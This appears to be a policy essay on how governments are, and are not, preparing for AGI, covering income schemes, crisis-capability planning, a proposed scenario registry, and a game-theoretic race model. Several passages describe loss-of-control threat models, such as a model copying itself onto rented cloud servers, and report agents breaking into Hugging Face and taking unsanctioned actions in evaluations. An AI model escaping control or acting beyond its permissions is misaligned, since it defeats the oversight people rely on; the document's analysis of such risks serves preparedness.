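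A negative income tax is attractive because it adjusts automatically to job losses. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a redundancy, and the cost stays modest if most people keep their jobs. If ten million people who had earned more than $24,000 lost all their income, the scheme would cost another $120 billion a year, and the government would also lose the taxes they used to pay. So a negative income tax would still need the kind of tax reform that OpenAI proposes.

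The US government tried the idea in several places between 1968 and 1982 and found that participants worked somewhat less. That was a strong objection when employers needed the workers, but it would be weaker if AI had taken the jobs. The DeepMind paper's evidence is less direct than those trials because it comes from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so it depends on the agents' assumptions about the economy.

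Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* arranges its economic proposals by how severe unemployment becomes. The company has committed $200 million to trials and evaluations of promising policies. An earlier list from Anthropic sorts nine categories of ideas by economic scenario.

All three companies would pay some of the taxes they discuss, but they also gain if voters believe somebody has a plan for sharing the proceeds, because frightened voters might demand a halt to AI development. Their research is still useful, provided governments do not consider only the options it covers. A slower rollout of AI, for example, would also protect jobs, but a company that sells AI is unlikely to recommend that first.

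### What governments have done about jobs

Several governments have tried policies like these for other reasons. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the payment in 2025 was $1,000. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018. Iceland's national government and the city of Reykjavik tested working weeks of 35 or 36 hours at full pay, and most workplaces maintained their output. These programs are useful evidence about small changes in ordinary economies, but not much evidence about what would happen if a large share of the population needed the money at once.

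The United States has come closest to acting on wealth funds. In 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan one, and his government has since bought into companies such as Intel and US Steel. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a partnership in this revolution". There appears to be no fund yet, and no rule on how citizens would get money from one.

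Britain has discussed job losses from AI more than it has planned for them. At a Bank of England event in 2026, the economist Anton Korinek warned in his slides of "unprecedented income concentration" if AGI reduces the value of labour, and suggested social insurance that does not depend on having a job. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind and now a non-executive member of the Treasury's board, wrote that "there is no plan", according to City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, which presents a catalogue of proposals for sharing the gains from AI, reaches the same conclusion about governments in general. The European report on AGI preparedness would cover social change, but the Commission has not ordered it.

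### Planning for emergencies without forecasts

Job losses would probably build up over months or years, so a government could correct its mistakes along the way. If an AI agent broke into a power company, officials might have only hours to respond. OpenAI's paper also proposes "model containment playbooks" for such emergencies, which are coordinated plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system.

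Governments usually rank disasters by their estimated likelihood and damage, then spend the most preparing for those ranked highest. An AI disaster's rank depends on its probability, which nobody knows. Suppose a certain kind of flood costs £1 billion and happens every other year, for an expected loss of £500 million a year, while an AI disaster would cost £100 billion. An expert who gives the AI disaster a one in ten chance each year would put its expected annual loss at £10 billion, twenty times the flood's, while an expert who gives it a one in a thousand chance would put the loss at £100 million, a fifth of the flood's.

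In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues propose a way to prepare for AI crises without estimating their likelihood. They note that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. An unfamiliar danger from advanced AI could be excluded on either ground.

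Their alternative starts with what a government must be able to do. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers tonight, someone would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge, with the legal power to get access to the cloud company and order a shutdown. Officials can check whether they have these abilities and powers without agreeing on how likely the event is.

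Mengesha and colleagues build a varied set of scenarios so that governments don't prepare only for whichever danger is in the news. The scenarios cover loss of control, a small group using AI to seize power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each of these four threats, they choose three either-or questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each combination of answers, which gives eight scenarios per threat. They then list 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model or containing its computing power.

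Raters assess every capability on the list for each scenario. They first answer yes or no to whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then give it a score from one to three for how well it would work and another for harm to bystanders. A government chooses its own rule for reading the results. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least moderately without causing severe side effects. A government more worried about the worst case can count only the most severe scenarios.

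The trial run suggests that the choice of rule often matters little. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Loss of control was the most demanding threat. Some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities in the trial, so a single gap could ruin the response. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise against biological and cyber threats.

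These results are limited because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, gave each rating at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They present the numbers as an illustration. The method still requires some judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Ranking disasters has the same weakness, but this approach at least produces a list of tasks that an official could assign.

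### Loss of control and the coordination gap

RAND, the American research institute, has worked on a response plan for loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues see this work as useful but limited to one part of the range of AI emergencies. They see the same limit in studies of emergency powers and of gaps in federal agencies.

Responding to an escaped model would also involve several organisations. The developer knows how the model behaves, a cloud company controls the computers, a hospital may be under attack, and only the government can compel any of them to act. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how these organisations would respond together. Even if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous failures, the probability that at least one of 100 independent failures gets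 through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The gap exists partly because a company that slows a release or keeps staff on standby pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also prefer to keep their options open, and a published promise to act at a certain point limits them. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing when they did not know where the danger point lay, because they no longer expected others to contribute.

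Other dangerous fields have dealt with this by agreeing on procedures in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear events, so officials in different countries can describe an accident in the same terms. Mengesha proposes a similar "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for conflicts and gaps.

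A company may find its emergency plan expensive to follow in a crisis, so Mengesha suggests that companies put up a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own conditions are met. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing. This proposal is stronger than the White House accord, which has no penalties, but no government has adopted the proposal, and somebody would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met. The plans would mostly stay confidential to protect trade secrets and to help keep the plans from attackers or from a model trying to avoid shutdown.

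### Whether any government is ready

There appears to be no published government plan for an AI system that escapes control, no office with clear responsibility for the response, and no public record of a national exercise on it.

The United States has done the most on related subjects. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise with AI companies, in which the participants talked through their response to an AI security incident. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Both are mainly about cybersecurity, and the playbook does not specify who may order a shutdown. The Pentagon committee on AGI is required to plan only for the armed forces, and there is no public sign that it has met.

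Britain tested all 23 of its general emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time had a team look for weaknesses in the assessment. But it lists AI in its risk register as a long-term influence on other risks rather than an emergency in its own right. The prime minister's new Cabinet committee on AI could lead the response to an AI emergency if he gave it that job. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but in November Estonia and Finland were still asking for a common procedure for serious incidents.

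Some of this work may be secret, as plans for responding to terrorist attacks often are. But hospitals, cloud companies and local officials cannot follow a plan they have never seen, so keeping all of it secret would itself be a flaw.

### Low-regret measures if AGI is far off

One way to persuade governments to prepare is to propose measures they would not regret if the forecasts proved wrong. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on global risks, and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to the US Capitol to discuss such measures. Two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part. The Federation's resulting report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), finds that the US government has not yet developed robust contingency plans for future AI systems.

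The report offers six options. The government would define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and watch for those abilities. It would build its own capacity to test models, run war games that include loss of control, and set up trusted channels for AI companies to share information. It would work more closely with allies. It would also create a hub for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to coordinate the work of separate agencies.

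Most of these would be worth doing even if AGI were decades away. For testing, raising CAISI's budget from $10 million a year to the roughly $80 million Britain spends would cost an extra $70 million a year. If AGI did not arrive until 2050, the extra spending would total about $1.7 billion, or roughly two hours of current federal spending. Meanwhile, the testers would be finding flaws in models that can already break into computer systems. War games are cheaper still. The case for the hub is weaker, because a new agency with little to do tends to survive and find other work. Giving the job to an existing office would be easier to reverse.

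The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a longer list of measures and a stricter test for including them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to slow the pace of frontier AI. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but think it would be impossible to do well without preparation. They set five conditions for each measure. It must cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. It should also target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid delaying the use of existing AI, avoid penalising cautious laboratories and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

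The recommendations on transparency are sound. Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more about how far AI is automating their research. They want Congress to require disclosure only about risks, including incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. If AGI is far off, these measures would add some paperwork, but the public would still learn sooner about accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Publishing technical details could help Chinese rivals, though Fist and colleagues think the leading companies in both countries already know most of the general trends.

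Work on resilience also passes easily, since better defences against hackers are useful whoever the hacker is. The case for verification technology is less clear, because countries may never need it if progress stalls, but the research is cheap and could also help to trace smuggled chips.

The recommendations on competition with China are harder to defend as low-regret. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer American lead would buy time to manage the risks and give Washington more influence in negotiations. Those benefits are large if AGI is near, but if it is far off, the US would have lost chip sales and worsened relations with China for a lead that mattered much less. The approach may also hinder the diplomacy they recommend by adding to Chinese suspicions that American limits are meant to keep China behind.

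## Why governments have made so little AGI policy

Set against the four questions, the nine cases look like this in early December 2026.

| Case | Does it name AGI or a capability near it? | Who must do what? | Who is responsible, with what resources? | What if nobody complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee | Yes, though the law does not define AGI | Pentagon officials must plan for it and report to Congress | Thirteen senior officials, with no staff or budget of their own | No penalty |
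| US testing of frontier models | No, only a secret threshold for hacking ability | Nobody, because developers volunteer | The NSA and other agencies; CAISI has $10 million a year | Nothing under the order, though the government stopped two models with export controls |
| White House accord | No, despite "Super Intelligence" in its title | Six companies promise to check and audit themselves | The companies, with the SI Force following up | No penalty |
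| State laws and bills in Congress | State laws cover loss of control; one bill would ban superintelligence | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents | State agencies, and no federal body yet | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California; the bills bind nobody |
| EU AI Act | No, but it covers the most capable models and loss of control | Developers must assess and reduce risks | The AI Office, whose testing unit had 36 people in August | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
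| Britain's AI Security Institute | It studies loss of control but has no AGI threshold | Nobody, because companies give access by consent | More than 100 technical staff and about $80 million a year | Nothing |
| China's plans | Perhaps, since the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI | Officials promote research; public chatbots must pass a security assessment | Ministries and the internet regulator | Regulators can suspend a service, but missing the research goal costs nothing |
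| UN and AI summits | An expert panel proposed AGI rules; the Paris Call covers loss of control | Nobody | A scientific panel of 40 and a network of testing agencies | Nothing |
| Plans for job losses and emergencies | Several proposals name AGI or superintelligence | Nobody, because no government has adopted them | No office appears to have clear responsibility | Nothing |

No measure in force both mentions AGI and lets a government punish companies. The Pentagon committee's mandate includes AGI, but the law binds only Pentagon officials. The EU and California can fine developers, but under laws that don't mention AGI. The bill from Sanders and Casar mentions AGI and would allow penalties against companies, but Congress has not passed it.

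In September The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. *Legea AI a UE, depășită după doar doi ani*, a Romanian account of the report by Antena 3, lists domestic politics, limited technical knowledge, divisions between the great powers and reluctance to fall behind in a race among the causes. Many countries were waiting for the United States and China to take the lead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on an EU advisory board for AI, told the newspaper that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*).

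### Counting mentions of AGI

Nobody appears to have counted how many laws, national strategies or parliamentary records mention AGI. The closest academic work, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), codes national strategies for other themes, such as innovation, sustainability, human rights and regional leadership in AI.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They read the legal texts provision by provision and recorded confirmed absences as well as the provisions they found. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in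 binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction had a binding evaluation duty for model developers.

The prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A rule about AGI would normally concern what a system can do, so such rules are probably rare. However, the count leaves out the United States and China, and general-purpose AI is a much wider subject than AGI.

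In January 2026, Roe used one AI model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them (*What Washington says about AGI*). Roughly 20 of the 535 members scored as taking AGI seriously, and for 151 the search found no substantial quotes about AI. Roe says the scores are noisy, and a few look generous. For example, the remark listed for Representative Brett Guthrie compares winning "the war for AI" with having the world's reserve currency, which is not obviously about AGI.

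In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) found that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress had made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude did the grading, and Amram checked nearly every senator but fewer of the representatives. The increase from Roe's figure of about 20 to Amram's 162 is probably too large to come from the method alone. However, the two counts don't form a trend line, because Roe's is about AGI, Amram's is about catastrophe, and an election came in between.

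### The missing definition

It is hard to write laws about AGI because it has no agreed definition, and governments have used this as a reason for caution. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a peer cited warnings from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that may evade human control (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government answered that there was "ongoing debate" about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A month earlier, it had said in a written answer that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

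Defining AGI is an obstacle to banning it. The Sanders and Casar bill could outlaw products already on sale, and Sobel's bill in Britain could cover a narrow hacking program. Other measures have been hindered much less. Congress created the Pentagon committee without defining AGI. The EU compares each model with the best ones on the market, and California counts the computation used in training. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample don't define general-purpose AI, and that definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least.

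Governments have made policy without an agreed definition before. The UN has never agreed on a comprehensive definition of terrorism, but most countries have laws against it. An emergency plan for a model that escapes its developer depends even less on a definition of AGI, since officials would only have to recognise that an AI system was running somewhere it should not be.

### Slow laws and fast models

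Congress can take several years to act. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei writes that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought AI could reach that level within a year or two if progress continued at its usual rate, and that even the governments now acting were at least a year behind.

Amodei sells the technology he describes, so his dates deserve some suspicion, but the EU's experience supports the general point. The Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission could not fine their makers until August 2026. By then the most worrying incidents were happening in companies' internal tests, which the Act may not cover.

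Governments can act quickly when they want to. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to obey the export controls in June. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of more than $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency. Legislatures are slow mainly when members disagree about whether a problem is urgent, so slowness better explains out-of-date laws than missing ones. Britain has been discussing a frontier AI law since 2023, and disagreement among ministers has held it up more than the parliamentary timetable has.

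### The fear of losing a race

Trump cites international competition most often. Asked in September whether he worried about AI causing human extinction, he said he didn't, and that he was concerned about the "very bad position" the United States would be in if it didn't win at AI (Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). European commissioners had a milder version of this worry that month. According to Antena 3, they were asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow.

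*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

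A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005, which is 0.01 divided by µ. But it would also add a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams keep full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

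If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the formula sets a team's safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.2, for example, chooses a safety of 0.6. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. Across all possible draws, the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know everything, the risk rises again, to five in twelve. A rival that considers losing as bad as disaster will give up almost all its precautions for a chance to win. If the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the rival 1.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without letting the rival overtake it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The leader's safety level equals its lead, so close races are the most dangerous.

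Putting other values into the paper's formulas, still with a µ of 2, shows how much enmity and the number of teams matter.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's progress raises the danger because the leader then knows exactly how much caution would lose it the race. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether precautions would make it lose, and with only two teams they probably wouldn't. This is a problem for proposals that governments publish test scores, since the scores would also show every laboratory where it stands. But when enmity is low and µ is small, Armstrong and colleagues find that it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only their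 own strength.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out most of what governments could do. It has a single winner and no regulator, each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can check anyone else's precautions. A treaty inspector would supply information about rivals' safety, as distinct from their capability, and this could make a promise to be careful believable. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

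The model also makes Trump's argument look odd. He says the United States is at least a year ahead of China, but in the model, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity takes full precautions, so a comfortable lead is a reason to be more careful. The model fits the American laboratories better, because several of them are closely matched and watch each other's benchmark results.

Fear of a race has held back some AGI policy. Trump put off signing his executive order in May because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. But the same fear has also produced AGI policy. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, recalls that a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Transformer's *Washington is waking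 up to AGI* reported that members of Congress asked about loss of control and superintelligence at a committee hearing on China. The law also requires the Pentagon committee to study adversaries' pursuit of AGI. So the race helps explain why governments prefer plans for winning to rules for slowing down.

The AI race explains less about countries that aren't in it. Ireland has no frontier laboratory, but it does have the European offices of many American technology companies. The Irish Times column *When Pope Leo and the IMF agree on AI’s dangers* (2026) argues that the government has implemented the EU's AI Act in the friendliest way imaginable for those companies, by dividing the work among existing agencies. Niamh Smyth, the minister responsible for AI, sees it differently. In *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), she told The Irish Times, "I don’t think self-regulation is any regulation".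 Both may be right, since Ireland can support strict European rules and still enforce them lightly.

### Too few experts

The staffing figures in the table support the complaint that governments lack expertise, at least in Washington and Brussels. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* adds that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI, which probably means fewer officials know from experience what it can do.

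Knowledge does seem to matter. Roe found that three of the members of Congress strongest on AI safety have some technical background. Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, at 75, was studying for a master's in machine learning.

A shortage of experts can't explain why governments that have experts don't give them any authority. Britain has some of the best AI testers of any government but still has no frontier AI law. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost every evaluation body in their sample had no power to act on its findings.

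### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have tried hard to shape what Congress thinks about advanced AI. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, describes lobbying by IBM and its allies. After months of talks with them, Jay Obernolte said that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, and he called licensing "the wrong path". Lieu wasn't persuaded of the danger either, and said he would "need to know what is the threat" before legislating.

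Leading the Future, a political fund that spends on elections and favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill on superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

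Some members of Congress also have their own money invested in AI. The news site Sludge counted at least 105, about one in five, whose households hold AI-related investments worth between $75 million and $287 million in total (Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*). At least 44 of them sit on committees that handle AI legislation. This is only weak evidence that personal investments hold back regulation, because most of the money is in large companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, which are in almost any share portfolio, and some of the heavily invested members have backed stricter rules.

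Lobbying is a good explanation for why particular laws came out weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, and New York's law lost its ban on unsafe releases. But lobbying doesn't explain well why nobody has planned for an escaped model, since companies have little reason to oppose such a plan. By September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown, and Trump wondered when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

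### Policy the public cannot see

Some AGI policy may be secret. The government has refused to publish its framework for testing models, and nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether its committee has met. Even publicly announced decisions can have undisclosed conditions. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". The department did not publish what would make it do so.

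Governments could hide war games, intelligence on rival laboratories or a plan to seize a data centre. They can't easily hide a statute, a large public agency or a treaty, which are the main things missing from the table. The table may therefore understate what the American government has done, but probably not what most other governments have done.

### The case for doing little

All these explanations assume that governments ought to have more AGI policy, which some serious people doubt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of that transformation to depend far more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make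 the same mistake of imagining a superintelligence that can overcome every practical obstacle.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may soon be very good at finding new drugs, but clinical trials take years, so diseases won't disappear as soon as the model exists. They think the useful work starts with questions such as whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial and how drug regulators would have to change. If the same applies to law, schools and hospitals, the most important AI policy looks like reform of existing institutions, and very little of it would have AGI in its title.

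They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, a government can't rely on keeping dangerous models scarce or on making every model well behaved. It has to make society more resilient, for instance by defending computer systems better. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The British finding that free Chinese models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking strongly supports this part of the argument.

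Regulating early can also produce bad rules. Amodei, who now wants strong regulation, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Laws written then might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. So Anthropic supported transparency laws, hoping they would produce evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence had arrived, and he proposed rules modelled on aviation, under which frontier models would have to pass technical tests and the government could block or reverse a release.

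The same essay mentions a reply to the case for waiting, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't see what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Waiting for evidence is sensible only if the first serious accident will be small, and nobody knows whether it will be small or enormous.

Another reply is that harm could start inside an AI company, before a model is released. The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe slow the spread of AI through hospitals and offices. They did not slow the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which came straight from a developer's test. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs. Better defences would limit the damage from such agents, but somebody also has to decide what a company may do with a model before release,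 and most existing law doesn't cover that. This seems to me the strongest reply, because it accepts nearly everything Kapoor and colleagues say about the wider economy.

The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to improving itself. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on messy ones. A year earlier, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) described where people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it agree. Both expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. That forecast may be too cautious, since METR's staff have raised their rating of the newest models at designing evaluations from clearly useless to borderline.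 Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, so they should notice early if agents improve.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the sceptical view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it tells us nothing about whether the view is correct.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument does not justify government inaction. The resilience they recommend costs public money, and reforming an institution is often harder than founding one. A government that had followed their advice would have more policies to list under the ninth case in the table, which is almost empty. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people have written detailed plans for building superintelligence but very few for preparing society to live with it. A RAND strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import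 AI 473*, reaches a similar conclusion on national security grounds. Because nobody knows how the next few years will go, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including on technology for verifying agreements and "break-glass plans" for a crisis.

### Whether the public wanted it

Public opposition does not explain why governments have made so little AGI policy. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In New Zealand, 81% of people think AI needs regulation, but the government has done very little, as McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway (2026) complain in *NZ’s approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance*. They had asked the country's political parties to support an open letter calling for regulation, but only the Greens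 signed.

But someone can favour AI rules in polls for years and never change a vote over them, and politicians know this. Polls on "AI regulation" are also weak evidence of what people think about AGI. The New Zealand paper is mostly about chatbots that encourage suicide, fake sexual images and lost jobs, and only briefly about longer-term safety. According to Parekh, a New York Times poll found 61% of likely American voters against building the data centres that AI needs, but many people oppose data centres because of their electricity bills.

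Until 2026, the public broadly agreed with regulation but didn't much care whether it happened. The midterm elections are the first real sign of a change. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell how many voters were thinking about superintelligence and how many about their power supply.

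### What changed in 2026

Events in 2026 changed politicians' minds more than a decade of arguments had. Lieu, who in 2024 wanted to know what the harm was, introduced his kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Obernolte, who thought licensing was "the wrong path", still hasn't endorsed it, but he has co-written a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model's development in an emergency.

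The pressure became acute in September. More than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly, warning that the laboratories were speeding towards systems they could not control. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, who said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

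On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the accord with the companies, and the following week he announced the SI Force. He did not explain the change, and the accord is weak enough that he may not have considered signing it a change of position.

Congress was slower, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out in April that Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology, including privacy and social media. Members went home to campaign without passing a law on frontier models.

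The states may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of the government in six more states. Many of the winning candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. Laws on those subjects wouldn't be AGI policy, but a legislature that wants to do more could start by copying California's law.
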